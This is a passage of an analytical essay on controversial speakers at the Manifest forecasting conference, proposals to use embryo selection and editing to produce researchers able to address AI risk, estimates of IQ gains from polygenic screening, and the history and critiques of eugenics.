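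Chen looked for notable people who had something interesting to say, would enjoy the conference and would please the audience. Hanania had helped run a forecasting competition and had written to a regulator in defence of a prediction market. Chen had heard Anomaly speak about embryo screening and was impressed that the technology was close to working. Another co-founder had invited Hsu and Khan. Chen found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful" and said he did not endorse everything his guests believed. He cared more about whether speakers had something to add than whether they had anything discreditable in their past.

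Chen also argued that prediction markets need people who disagree, because someone has to take the other side of each bet. He hoped that meeting in person would remind opponents that they were all human. The conference had security guards, two people to take complaints, and a list of banned people. Attendees gave it an average of 9.0 out of 10 when the organisers asked if they would recommend it to a friend.

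Chen said Manifest was mostly not an effective altruism event. He guessed that 15 to 25 per cent of attendees considered themselves effective altruists, and said no effective altruist funder had sponsored it. But he described himself and his two fellow organisers as "proudly EA".

### Who stays away

Before the 2024 conference, the organisers discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen worried about what he called evaporative cooling, in which provocative guests put off reasonable ones and so make up a larger share of those who remain. He tried to counter this by inviting more people who were "warm, kind and gracious", and later thought he could have gone further.

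The effect can grow quickly. Suppose 25 of 500 attendees, or 5 per cent, come mainly to talk about HBD. If the guest list attracts 25 more of them and 100 other people stay at home, the share rises to 50 out of 425, or nearly 12 per cent, even if the programme stays the same.

At least one person stayed at home, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank. He told Chen that he would normally be keen to attend but did not want to help "balance out" people with offensive opinions. In support, he cited an essay by Hanania that he had misread. In it, Hanania had called it "deranged" that pronouns upset him more than genocide did. The forecaster later apologised for the mistake but still wanted nothing to do with Hanania. Another member answered that Hanania defends surrogacy and animal welfare to a right-wing audience that seldom hears such arguments, and that, if he had to choose, he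 would rather have Hanania at the conference than the forecaster.

In the same discussion, a black attendee who had nearly stayed away because of Hanania gave the most balanced view. At the event, the attendee walked past Hanania as someone asked why black people "perform so poorly in so many domains". The attendee had good conversations with several of the provocative guests and generally preferred events that allow such arguments, but disliked how often the arguments were about black people. The attendee wrote that other black people might reasonably refuse to come, and that nobody should take their reaction as a lack of curiosity.

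Chen's score of 9.0 doesn't reflect the views of people who stayed away, because only attendees could fill in the form. The critics' evidence is also incomplete. They can name a few people who stayed away, but nobody knows how many did, or how many others would have stayed away from a more cautious conference.

### Thorstad's series and the replies to it

In 2024 Thorstad began a series about HBD on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, with instalments on Manifest, LessWrong and Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists read. He treats HBD as a modern form of race science, and collects what people in or near these communities have written about it and whom they have invited. He has also published academic criticism of longtermism, so he knows these communities much better than most journalists.

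When a forum member shared the instalment on Alexander, one reader complained that Thorstad quoted unpopular opinions without showing that they were false. That complaint is fair if the question is whether HBD is true, but Thorstad was mainly trying to show how often these communities welcome it, which he can do with quotations.

Whether Thorstad quoted fairly matters more. Alexander once parodied press coverage of effective altruism by imagining journalists accusing Mark Zuckerberg of loving his children for publicity. Thorstad quoted this without the punchline, a demand that someone make it harder to be nice to one's children. He also criticised Alexander for picking Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*, as "welfare czar" in an imaginary government. Some readers called the whole list of appointments a joke, since it put Bitcoin's anonymous inventor in charge of the US Treasury.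 Others thought the names broadly matched Alexander's politics. Two disputed quotations do not discredit Thorstad's long series, but anyone relying on it should check the originals.

Another reader recalled a regular commenter on Alexander's former blog, with an openly antisemitic username, who had explained how the far right recruits people from communities like theirs. The commenter wrote that arguments about IQ are "entry points to non-universalist thought". He said many converts start as libertarians who believe in the same moral rules for everyone, then come to believe that races differ in intelligence, and that some go on to care about their own race for its own sake. He was describing something close to ideological capture, which he hoped to bring about, but his account does not show that he often succeeded.

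### Should such views have a platform?

Philosophers have long argued about whether offensive opinions should be heard, mostly with universities in mind. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing them in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that even if it is false, people who never hear it forget why they reject it.

Philip Kitcher replied to Mill in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He considered research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to some valued role. If the results seem to support the idea, the group's members are worse off, but if the results count against it, they gain little, because prejudice survives. People who are already prejudiced also tend to overrate evidence on their side. If apparent support would lower the group's wellbeing by ten units and a refutation would raise it by one, the research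 would do harm on average whenever the chance of apparent support was above one in eleven. Kitcher concluded that scientists have a duty not to do such research, but he opposed a ban, partly because people would think the authorities were hiding the truth.

James Flynn's career is a good argument against Kitcher's position. Flynn, who trained in moral and political philosophy, set out in the 1970s to refute Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who thought genes explained much of the IQ gap between black and white Americans. While checking Jensen's evidence, he noticed that average IQ scores were rising far too fast for genes to be responsible, a trend now called the Flynn effect. In 2006 he and the economist William Dickens estimated that black Americans had narrowed the gap by four to seven points in thirty years. If Flynn had refused to engage with Jensen, Jensen's critics would have lacked one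 of their strongest arguments.

In a 2020 article, Nathan Cofnas, whose position is much closer to Jensen's, defended research on group differences. He argued that social policies may fail if policymakers wrongly assume that only environments matter, and that societies should work out in advance how to treat people justly if researchers find genetic differences. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues replied that the journal should not have published the article because it misrepresented the science. Preparing for an unwelcome result is sensible, but a just society would owe people the same rights whatever the result, and it can establish that without the research.

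Flynn and Jensen argued in books and journals, where each could check the other's data. Conference speakers are also invited, and Neil Levy argued in a 2019 article on no-platforming that an invitation is itself a kind of evidence, because it suggests that informed people consider the speaker worth hearing. A rival who answers the speaker on stage cannot cancel that signal, and may even strengthen it by agreeing to debate. Levy's argument applies quite well to a web page of "special guests" that gives no reason for honouring each one. Visitors to the page had no way to know that Chen had invited Hanania for his work on prediction markets.

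The history of American eugenics gives both sides some support. While T. H. Morgan kept his objections private, the public heard mostly from Charles Davenport, so critics have a reason to argue in the open. But people listened to Davenport partly because the Carnegie Institution employed him, which is a reason for institutions to be careful about whom they honour.

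## Genetic enhancement proposed as an answer to AI risk

Jonathan Anomaly's and GeneSmith's sessions at Manifest were about reprogenetics, or choosing children's genes. Some people in the rationalist community see it as much more than a way to have healthier children. They think people alive now may not be smart enough to make advanced AI safe, and that reprogenetics is the most likely way to produce people who are.

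GeneSmith, a software developer who runs a gene-editing start-up, published *How to Make Superbabies* on LessWrong in February 2025. It received 649 points and 363 comments, more than any of GeneSmith's other posts. A sequel followed in April 2026. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, has argued the case at greater length. He spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, trying to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he decided neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes reprogenetics and has no connection with the university.

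### Why cleverer people might help

The argument starts from the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what people would want. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen claims that handling advanced AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the few decades available. He therefore wants many people who are seven standard deviations above average in mental ability. That would be an IQ of 205, far beyond what tests can measure. About one person in a trillion would reach it by chance, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived.

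His experience is weak evidence that alignment is so hard, because seven years is a short time for a difficult problem and few people were working on it then. If ordinary researchers can solve alignment, perhaps with help from AI systems they have reason to trust, humanity does not need the children for this purpose.

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), explains in *HIA and X-risk part 1* why he expects human intelligence amplification ("HIA") to do more good than harm. He thinks it takes far more understanding to build an AI that benefits humanity than one that destroys it, just as surgery takes more knowledge than cutting someone open, and the builders may get only one attempt. Greater intelligence should therefore help careful people more than reckless ones. He also hopes that smarter AI developers would see the danger and stop, or that developers would find it harder to ignore critics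 who were obviously smarter than they were.

He adds a version of Bostrom's "reversal test". He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. He admits that this is not a proof. Someone who thinks AI is arriving too fast could also dispute the claim about lower intelligence, because slightly less intelligent people might have invented AI later.

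The obvious objection is that many of the enhanced children would grow up to build dangerous AI, as many clever people do now. Benson-Tilsen calls this objection valid, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he tried to list every way enhancement might increase the risk. His main reply is that if society steers clever people into dangerous work, repairing society is another hard problem that needs more brainpower. By this reasoning, any harm that clever people do becomes a reason for more enhancement, so it is hard to imagine what could count against it. He also admits he believes in enhancement partly "because Yudkowsky says so", which is a poor reason for anyone who doubts Yudkowsky's judgement.

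Several readers of GeneSmith's essay asked whether the children would be good as well as clever. GeneSmith answered that researchers know very little about the genetics of personality and would need data from millions of people to learn more. One reader said this was starting to sound like AI development, where developers increase a system's abilities first and hope to deal with its values later. Others replied that most people are at least harmless, and that a clever child cannot copy or rapidly redesign itself as an AI might. That is a real difference, but Muller wanted sperm donors to be kind, and Graham's sperm bank dropped that aim.

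Benson-Tilsen prefers to work on embryos because researchers can learn which genes matter by studying people who already exist. An experiment on an adult brain would take months or years and produce a single result, and adult brains have lost much of their flexibility. He says he would probably switch if someone started a huge, well-funded project to enhance adults.

### How much embryo selection can raise IQ

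Companies already sell a weak form of enhancement. After in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo. The company reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. If parents care only about intelligence, they implant the embryo with the highest score. Their expected gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly:

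E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and E(n) is how many standard deviations above the average the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. R² is the share of the differences in IQ between people that the score predicts. The formula divides it by two because siblings' scores have only about half the variance of strangers' scores.

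According to Oxley (2024), the best polygenic scores from 2018 predicted between 4.4 and 4.8 per cent of the differences in intelligence. With five embryos, E(n) is 1.16, and an R² of 0.04 gives a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. A 2019 article in *Cell* gives the same figure, and Mother Jones cites the article as evidence that selection achieves very little.

Newer scores predict better. Herasight screens embryos for health risks, height, longevity and IQ at a laboratory in North Carolina (NPR, 2026). Its researchers tested the company's own score on British volunteers and report an R² of 16.4 per cent in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* gives a similar upper figure of 18 per cent for cognitive and educational outcomes.

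These percentages come from comparing unrelated people. Like Galton's figures for judges' sons, they may include the benefits of upbringing and so exaggerate what selection can do. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* (Lin et al., 2025) explains that such family effects are especially large for cognitive and educational traits. Comparing siblings removes most of them. When Herasight's researchers compared 4,642 sibling pairs, the correlation between score and test result fell from 0.41 to 0.36. They then adjusted it up to about 0.45, because the test took only a few minutes and measured ability imperfectly.

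| What one assumes about the score | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| A 2018 score, R² of 4% | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Herasight's score, tested on unrelated people | 5.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Herasight's score, tested on siblings | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| The same, adjusted for the short test | 5.6 points | 7.3 points |

In the discussion of *The practical guide to superbabies*, GeneSmith's 2026 sequel, the gain from selecting among ten embryos is given as about 8 points, or about 13 with a perfect score. The 8-point figure, which is for today's technology, is slightly above the table's most favourable row. Gains should be measured against an average embryo, because that is what parents who skipped the test would get. Comparing the top-scoring of ten embryos with the bottom-scoring one would give a larger figure of nearly 15 points.

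The psychologist Sophie von Stumm told Mother Jones that "we're talking about a very minimal gain" and that selecting embryos for intelligence was "pretty impossible". She is right about the 2018 scores. If Herasight's results are correct, the gain is modest rather than minimal, but outsiders cannot fully check the results because the company keeps its scoring method secret.

The calculation also assumes that parents choose on IQ alone and that the chosen embryo leads to a birth. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos. The score works best for people of European descent, and Herasight's researchers found that its effect was only about two-thirds as large among African Americans. Anomaly, now the company's communications director, said that looking at predicted IQ by itself is "borderline nonsense" and advises clients to consider serious health risks first.

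Individual results would vary widely. The same discussion of the 2026 guide puts the remaining uncertainty for one embryo at a standard deviation of 9.3 points. About one in five children selected as embryos for a predicted gain of 8 points would therefore score below the average for that couple's embryos.

A small gain in average IQ can still noticeably increase the number of people with very high scores. If 10,000 children averaged 108 instead of 100, with the same spread, about 68 of them would score above 145, instead of 13 or 14. Herasight's standard product costs $50,000 a couple, so this would cost $500 million for about 55 extra people at a level that is common among leading scientists. It might be a good investment for society, but it would not produce the people Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

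### More embryos or hundreds of edits

More embryos would not be enough either, because the gain grows very slowly. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 would raise it only from about 7 points to about 15. Researchers hope to reach such numbers through in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs from skin or blood cells. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Anomaly considers this technique a priority but says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

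GeneSmith's 2025 essay relied mainly on gene editing. GeneSmith estimated that choosing the best of 500 embryos would add about 12 IQ points, while making 500 edits would add about 50. The record at the time was about ten edits in one cell line. Scientists would edit a stem cell, grow copies, read their DNA to check for mistakes, and repeat until they had made all the changes. They would then have to turn the stem cell into an embryo. The biologist Sergiy Velychko had reported a promising way to do this in mice, and GeneSmith was looking for $4 million to test it in marmosets.

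Readers found several problems with the estimate. A genetic variant can be associated with high IQ without causing it, often because it sits close to the variant that does, and editing the wrong one would achieve nothing. Many variants may also push the same feature of the brain in one direction, so a hundred edits could overshoot the best level even if one might help. GeneSmith replied that most known effects add together, and that breeders had increased the weight of chickens by about 40 standard deviations. But breeders can see how each generation turns out and stop breeding from the animals that turn out badly.

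A reader asked what would happen if edited people developed a new disease at 30, after millions of parents had used the technique. GeneSmith answered that every pair of siblings is a natural experiment, because each inherits a random mix of their parents' genes. Siblings are evidence that ordinary mixtures of common variants are usually safe, but they provide no evidence about the safety of the editing process and little about combinations that have never occurred.

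GeneSmith has corrected some of the essay's figures, including an estimated gain in life expectancy that was three times too large. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who writes about reproductive technology, rejects the whole idea. Paul Froelich: Uncensored's *The Billionaire Broligarchs Want to Live Forever* (2026) quotes him as saying that editing a gene for intelligence "could be catastrophic" and that "we are just not there yet".

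### Children who would be 25 in 2052

A child born in 2027 will be 25 in 2052, about the earliest age when most people do original research. A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* raised this problem and pointed out that advanced AI could arrive within 15 years. GeneSmith agrees that the odds are poor. The 2025 essay said that AI would more likely than not take over before the first enhanced generation grew up, and that gene editing would matter in perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of possible futures. It presented the plan as a backup that would cost far less than AI companies were spending.

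In *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (2026), Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics would be "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) came within 15 years, but he doubts that anyone should be so confident about the date. He thinks current systems mostly copy skills that people have already demonstrated and are still well behind at forming new ideas. That gap has narrowed quickly in 2026, especially in mathematics, so this part of his case is now weaker.

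His numerical argument also assumes that AGI has a 5 per cent chance each year of arriving and killing everyone, and that enhanced people would end the danger after 50 years. Speeding up the research so that they end it after 40 years would save the world if AGI would otherwise have arrived in the ten years between. The chance of that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, it is still about 1 per cent.

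The arithmetic is correct, and a 1 per cent reduction in the risk of extinction would be very valuable. But the calculation assumes that the enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they had a one in ten chance of success, the two figures would fall to about 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that someone's work today can bring success forward by ten years. At the same yearly risks, a child born in 2027 would have a 28 or 7 per cent chance of reaching 25 before AGI arrived.

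Supporters answer that governments could halt AI development. *New cause area* calls a pause or slowdown "the top priority", and Benson-Tilsen asks what people would do with that time. He compares a pause to bailing water out of a leaking boat, which is pointless unless someone also mends the hull. But the pause would have to last until strong enhancement existed and the enhanced children had grown up, probably 30 years or more. Governments that could enforce a ban for that long would already have controlled the most urgent part of the danger. Ordinary researchers would also have had those 30 years to work on alignment, so it is harder to say how much enhanced researchers would add.

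### Investors and legal limits

Several rich AI investors have also backed embryo companies. Mother Jones lists Peter Thiel, the Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong, Marc Andreessen, the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and his husband. Thiel's fund led a $3.5 million investment in Nucleus, which screens embryos for IQ and has advertised on the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby". Armstrong, Altman and others put $30 million into Preventive, which aims to edit embryos.

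These investments are not good evidence that the backers accept the AI argument. Preventive says it aims only to prevent disease, and Orchid, another screening company, does not offer IQ scores. Bootstrap Bio did make the argument openly. Its founders wrote in 2023 that everyone's life depended on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" could learn to control AI. The company later closed because it ran out of money, so investors seem more interested in healthier babies than in genetic enhancement as an answer to AI risk.

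Critics expect the companies to pursue intelligence enhancement anyway. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that she "wouldn't take them at their word", because so much of their money comes from people interested in intelligence. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov said the embryo editors' "sole purpose is 'baby improvement'". The investors' stated interests support Denbow's doubts, but Urnov's claim goes too far, since parents who carry a serious genetic disease have an obvious reason to avoid passing it on.

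The law treats editing and selection very differently. Australia, Britain, the European Union and the United States prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, according to Mother Jones. Congress also bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, so private investors decide what scientists study. China imprisoned the biophysicist He Jiankui for three years after he announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, but in 2025 it issued rules that may allow some work on reproductive cells. GeneSmith counted more than a dozen countries with no ban and hoped to persuade a laboratory to start a business abroad.

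American companies, by contrast, can sell embryo selection with little oversight. An opinion article in Live Science (2026) warns that without stronger regulation, screening for disease could lead to selection for intelligence, athleticism or skin tone. EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026) reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers this kind of screening not ready for clinical use. The benefits may also be smaller than buyers hope. Herasight says that most people gain one to four years of healthy life by choosing the healthiest embryo. Scott Alexander tried its tool on a set of twenty embryos for *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* and found a gain of 1.66 years.

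### Genomic emancipation

Benson-Tilsen knows that a movement to choose children's genes needs an answer to the history of eugenics. In *genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he notes that eugenicists disagreed about politics, race and how heredity worked, and that some of their policies were voluntary. He concludes that they all accepted what he calls the Eugenical Maxim. It holds that some traits are good and others bad for future children, that these traits matter enormously because there will be so many children, and that "we" should therefore use whatever tools are available to spread the good ones.

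He thinks the problem is the word "we" in the maxim. People who accept the maxim assume that their own group's judgement about traits is right for everyone, which makes it easier for them to rank people by their traits, treat disagreement as ignorance and give the state power over reproduction. He compares this to an ideology that starts with the harmless belief that some things are better to say than others, but soon needs a Ministry of Truth if it holds that society must make everyone say the good things.

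He accepts that some traits are better than others, and he would like children to be healthy, intelligent and kind. But he argues that this does not entitle anyone to choose for other people's children. An unborn child cannot choose, so he gives the decision to the parents, who are closest to the child and most likely to care about it. He calls this genomic emancipation. It resembles liberal eugenics, but he is wary of even a liberal philosopher's list of traits that would suit every plan of life, because a government could one day enforce it.

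The essay proposes practical rules based on this principle. A government could give all parents vouchers for reprogenetics, but not vouchers specifically for avoiding autism. Genetic counsellors should inform parents without pushing them towards a choice, and clinics should keep those choices private. Clinics should let parents decide about each trait separately rather than sell a single "health index", because whoever designs the index in effect makes the choice. Society should listen carefully to people whose parents chose their genes, and should probably discourage or ban most genetic discrimination. The essay also calls for open research, licensed technology and perhaps antitrust laws, so that no company can control what parents can choose.

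When Mother Jones asked what would stop billionaires from taking over the technology, Benson-Tilsen said he had not thought about it much. His essay gives a better answer, but it depends on companies sharing their methods, which Herasight does not do. In the discussion of the 2026 guide, a supporter of reprogenetics called it a red flag that Herasight included IQ screening only in its $50,000 product and not in its $20,000 one.

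Benson-Tilsen's rules also make it hard to prevent parents from making choices that cancel each other out, such as choosing ever taller sons. A reader pointed out that he had ruled out laws, social pressure and steering by counsellors, which left only appeals to conscience. Benson-Tilsen suggested strong professional rules for clinics, or a ban only if something like 95 per cent of voters supported it, but he was not satisfied with this answer and conceded that "maybe there does have to be some kind of ban".

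### Disability and the right to choose

Critics from the disability rights movement object even when parents are free to choose. In 1999 the bioethicists Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch set out the movement's case against prenatal testing, much of which also applies to embryos. On this view, parents who reject a future child because of one trait judge the whole person by it, and their choice sends a hurtful message to people who live with that trait. Critics add that disabled people often suffer more from how others treat them than from the condition itself.

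Parents can want to prevent a condition without despising or insulting people who have it, as when a woman takes folic acid to reduce her child's risk of spina bifida. But folic acid protects a child she will have anyway, while embryo selection replaces one possible child with another. Intelligence is especially sensitive because American and British eugenicists used low intelligence to justify sterilising people or locking them up. Denbow argues that trying to improve IQ through genetics supports the false idea that some people are "more worthwhile".

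Benson-Tilsen takes part of this seriously. He quotes a deaf parent who celebrated on learning that her daughter was deaf, and suggests that the Deaf community, rather than the state, might vote on whether to ban parents from deliberately having a deaf child. He admits that this conflicts with parents' freedom. A vote would also do little to protect the community, because more than 90 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents. If most of those parents chose hearing embryos, the number of deaf people would shrink whatever the community decided. Those who remained might find it harder to get interpreters, schools and political attention.

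### Can the programme stay neutral?

Benson-Tilsen calls reducing the danger from AI "a strong background motivation" for his work, yet his rules forbid anyone to push parents towards choosing intelligence. He thinks he can hope for a result without steering people to it. This is reasonable in ordinary life. For example, a government may pay for mathematics teaching because it wants better engineers, and still let every child decide what to study.

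Even when parents choose freely, they can choose only among traits that others have chosen to measure and offer. The same methods would work for both disease and intelligence, but researchers must gather data on each trait separately, and a funder worried about AI has a reason to pay for research on intelligence first. Herasight can already predict IQ and height to some extent, but nobody sells a useful score for kindness or good judgement.

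The conflict would be sharper if every couple had a voucher and nearly all of them used it to reduce their children's risk of cancer and ignored IQ. Someone who believed that more very intelligent children would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would expect them to save 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. To that person, a small bonus for choosing intelligence would seem a trivial interference by comparison, and the argument from AI risk would support offering it even though the rules of genomic emancipation forbid it.

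In his own history of eugenics, Benson-Tilsen lists the belief that the whole future of a country or the world is at stake among the attitudes that led to abuse, and he warns that urgency can push aside liberal principles and compassion. People who want enhanced children because AI may kill everyone share that belief and urgency, however kind their intentions. Many people who worry about AI expect a catastrophe within decades, whereas the eugenicists feared a slow decline over generations.

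In the discussion of the 2026 guide, one supporter disliked the word "superbabies" because it made children sound like products and assumed a single idea of what is good. Another wanted to reserve the word for children who might be clever enough to solve alignment, and joked that anyone less gifted than the mathematician John von Neumann was "merely sparkling genetically enhanced offspring".

A plan to produce many extraordinarily intelligent people for humanity's sake comes very close to eugenics as Wilson defines it, even if every parent chooses freely, because it aims to change which traits the next generation has. It is not eugenics by Benson-Tilsen's definition as long as nobody imposes a standard. His plan can achieve what he hopes for within his own rules if enough parents want very intelligent children, and many probably do. If too few do, his rules require him to accept their choices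 and give up on that result.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who would keep that promise. Benson-Tilsen admits that a supporter of parental freedom and a eugenicist could recommend many of the same first steps. Anomaly now speaks for a company that sells reproductive choices to parents, but his paper "Defending Eugenics" warned of "bad effects on the gene pool" if educated women had too few children.

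## Five explanations of what went wrong, tested against the cases

Benson-Tilsen and Anomaly both say that parents should decide. Whether that is enough depends on what was wrong with earlier eugenics. If the problem was compulsion, leaving the choice to parents removes it. If the problem was ranking people, or trusting experts whom nobody could overrule, most of it would remain even if parents were free to choose.

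Writers have also blamed bad science and the belief that enormous stakes justify harm. All five explanations could be partly true. One way to test them is to look for places where the harm occurred without the supposed cause, and places where the supposed cause was present but little harm occurred.

### State coercion

*You're probably a eugenicist* separates the idea of eugenics from the worst things people did in its name. It points out that few people reject democracy because democracies voted for slavery, or psychiatry because psychiatrists invented the lobotomy. Israel and Denmark encourage prenatal testing and also provide well for disabled people. There is no obvious victim when Dor Yeshorim, a Jewish organisation, tests couples before marriage so that two carriers of a disease such as Tay-Sachs can avoid having children together.

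The British Eugenics Society's letters are a closer comparison with Carrie Buck's case, because the Society wanted much the same thing as Virginia but could not compel anyone. Aylward and McGuire (2025), in *Defective data*, found 47 enquiries about sterilisation in its files from 1930 to 1936. Nine came from people who considered themselves disabled and did not want to pass on a condition. One of them, Mr H, had deformed hands and feet, as did the youngest of his six children. He could not afford a private surgeon, so members of the Society's council paid for one. He was very grateful, and nobody had wronged him in the way Virginia wronged Buck.

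In another, more troubling letter, a man of thirty described himself as the child of a mixed marriage and "a little dark", with weak eyes and a bone disease. He asked to be sterilised so that no child of his would face these health problems or "racial troubles". He may have been thinking of other people's prejudice, but he listed his ancestry alongside his illnesses. A ban on compulsion would not have helped him.

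Coercion also describes the harm more than it explains it. Swedish officials who refused to discharge people from institutions unless they signed a consent to sterilization had to believe that this was an acceptable way to treat them. The other explanations are possible reasons for that belief.

### India, 1975–1977

Scott Alexander (2023), in *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, tests the coercion explanation with a fictional dialogue. One character, Adraste, argues that Galton asked for voluntary, scientific eugenics but his followers forcibly sterilised people, so it is safest not to think about eugenics at all. She says she would oppose any other idea with a similar record. Alexander replies that she would not, because hardly anyone blames the ideas behind a much larger sterilisation campaign.

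In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine. He wrote that the United States should have encouraged India to sterilise every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay gave each state a sterilisation quota. Government employees lost pay and promotion until they had the operation or persuaded enough other people to have it. Rickshaw drivers needed a sterilisation certificate to renew their licences, and patients needed one for free hospital treatment. Police picked up poor men at railway stations and bus stops for sterilisation, regardless of age or marital status.

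Alexander puts the number of people sterilised at about eight million in two years, and thinks well under half of them volunteered. According to his essay, the Ford and Rockefeller foundations provided much of the money, and the World Bank made its help conditional on more sterilisations.

The campaign needed no theory of heredity, because population forecasts persuaded officials that births to certain people were a public danger, as pedigrees of the "feebleminded" had in Virginia. Yet Ehrlich later won some of the most valuable prizes in science, while University College London removed Galton's name from a building in 2020.

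Alexander goes too far in saying that Ehrlich's ideas led to several million forced sterilisations. India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, and Sanjay Gandhi would have known that the population was growing without Ehrlich's book. The book is better evidence of what educated Westerners were willing to accept.

### Bad science

*Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science* (Lockhart and Satya-Murti, 2024) treats eugenics as one of the most destructive pseudosciences. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen is more careful, arguing that eugenic thinking declined in the 1940s and 1950s largely because growing knowledge of heredity showed how inefficient eugenic selection was.

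Plenty of evidence supports blaming bad science. Davenport wrongly attributed pellagra to heredity, and Laughlin's prison figures misled Congress. The Nazis killed most of Germany's schizophrenic patients, but schizophrenia is about as common there now as elsewhere, because thousands of genes contribute to it and healthy people carry them too.

If bad science was the main cause, though, correcting it should have reduced support for eugenics. We can check this using Reginald Punnett's 1917 calculation, which rests on the formula q/(1 + nq). If a recessive gene variant starts at frequency q, the formula gives its frequency after n generations in which nobody with the condition has children.

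Put another way, 1/q rises by exactly one each generation. If 1 person in 100 has the condition at first, 1/q starts at 10, so after n generations 1 person in (10 + n)² has it:

| Generations | People affected | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 121 | 17.4% |
| 2 | 1 in 144 | 30.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 169 | 40.8% |
| 10 | 1 in 400 | 75% |
| 22 | About 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

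Punnett calculated how many generations each tenfold fall would need. Reaching 1 in 1,000 would take 22, reaching 1 in 10,000 another 68, and reaching 1 in 100,000 another 216. Opponents of sterilisation quoted him with delight.

In 1924 Ronald Fisher replied using the same numbers, but he looked at the first few generations. He thought a fall of 17.4 per cent in one generation and more than 40 per cent in three was well worth having. He also thought sterilisation would achieve more than Punnett had estimated, because people with the condition tended to have children with each other and so would carry more of the harmful variants than Punnett assumed. *The Duty of Medicine to the Race* (1929), a doctor's address in Bristol, cited Fisher for a fall of one-third in the first generation.

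Fisher's arithmetic was right, but the assumptions behind it did not fit the real population. On Punnett's assumptions, about 19 per cent of affected people should have at least one affected parent. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold, who had worked with such families for years, put the proportion at about 5 per cent, although he counted only parents whom doctors had certified. He called Fisher's figure an absurdity. The Eugenics Society quietly dropped the figure from its main pamphlet in late 1930 but kept campaigning.

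Diane Paul and the biologist Hamish Spencer found that many geneticists who understood Punnett's result supported eugenics anyway. Punnett was one of them, and he wanted to restrict the births of healthy carriers as well. Herbert Jennings, who did much to explain the mathematics to the public, wrote that "every case saved is a gain".

*A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* (Paul, 2001) adds that the dates do not fit Roll-Hansen's account. Geneticists had made the relevant discoveries by 1918, but Germany, Japan and several Scandinavian countries passed sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940. Paul thinks the Depression explains the timing better, because it was cheaper to sterilise people and send them home than to keep them in institutions. Many supporters of the laws did not care whether "mental deficiency" was hereditary, so no discovery in genetics could have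 changed their minds. They thought people who had it would be bad parents in any case.

Paul also sees weaknesses in this argument. It relies on a few famous geneticists, and a discovery may take decades to affect policy. People also drew different conclusions from the same mathematics at different times. In the 1920s most people took Punnett's result as a reason to look for hidden carriers, but by the 1970s it seemed to prove that eugenics was futile. Paul attributes this change to a new respect for individual rights. On the separate question of race, Provine (1986) argues that both better science and cultural change led geneticists to change their minds.

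Fisher's case is the hardest to explain as a result of bad science. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer et al., 2021) reports that he criticised a eugenic study of London paupers because it had no control group and could not separate heredity from environment. He knew what good evidence looked like, and he remained a eugenicist all his life. Better science would have spared some people, including Buck. But even if all of Virginia's diagnoses had been correct, the state would still have sterilised people who wanted children.

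### One scale of worth

Lionel Penrose attacked the ranking itself. In a 1949 talk to the Eugenics Society, he observed that biologists measure fitness by survival and reproduction. By that standard, the large, poor families that worried his audience were fitter than the people in the room, and "the superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory". He was teasing, but his serious point was that eugenicists had chosen a standard and written as if it were a fact of nature. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar diagnosis, that eugenicists took their own standard to be right for everyone's children. Aylward and colleagues quote a 1951 letter from the Society's secretary, C. P. Blacker, calling Penrose's pronouncements "just about our most serious problem".

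All the eugenic programmes ranked people, and so did some people whom other eugenicists ranked low. W. E. B. Du Bois and Kelly Miller, two leading black American thinkers, rejected the white eugenicists' ranking of races, but they made distinctions of their own and wanted educated black families to have more children.

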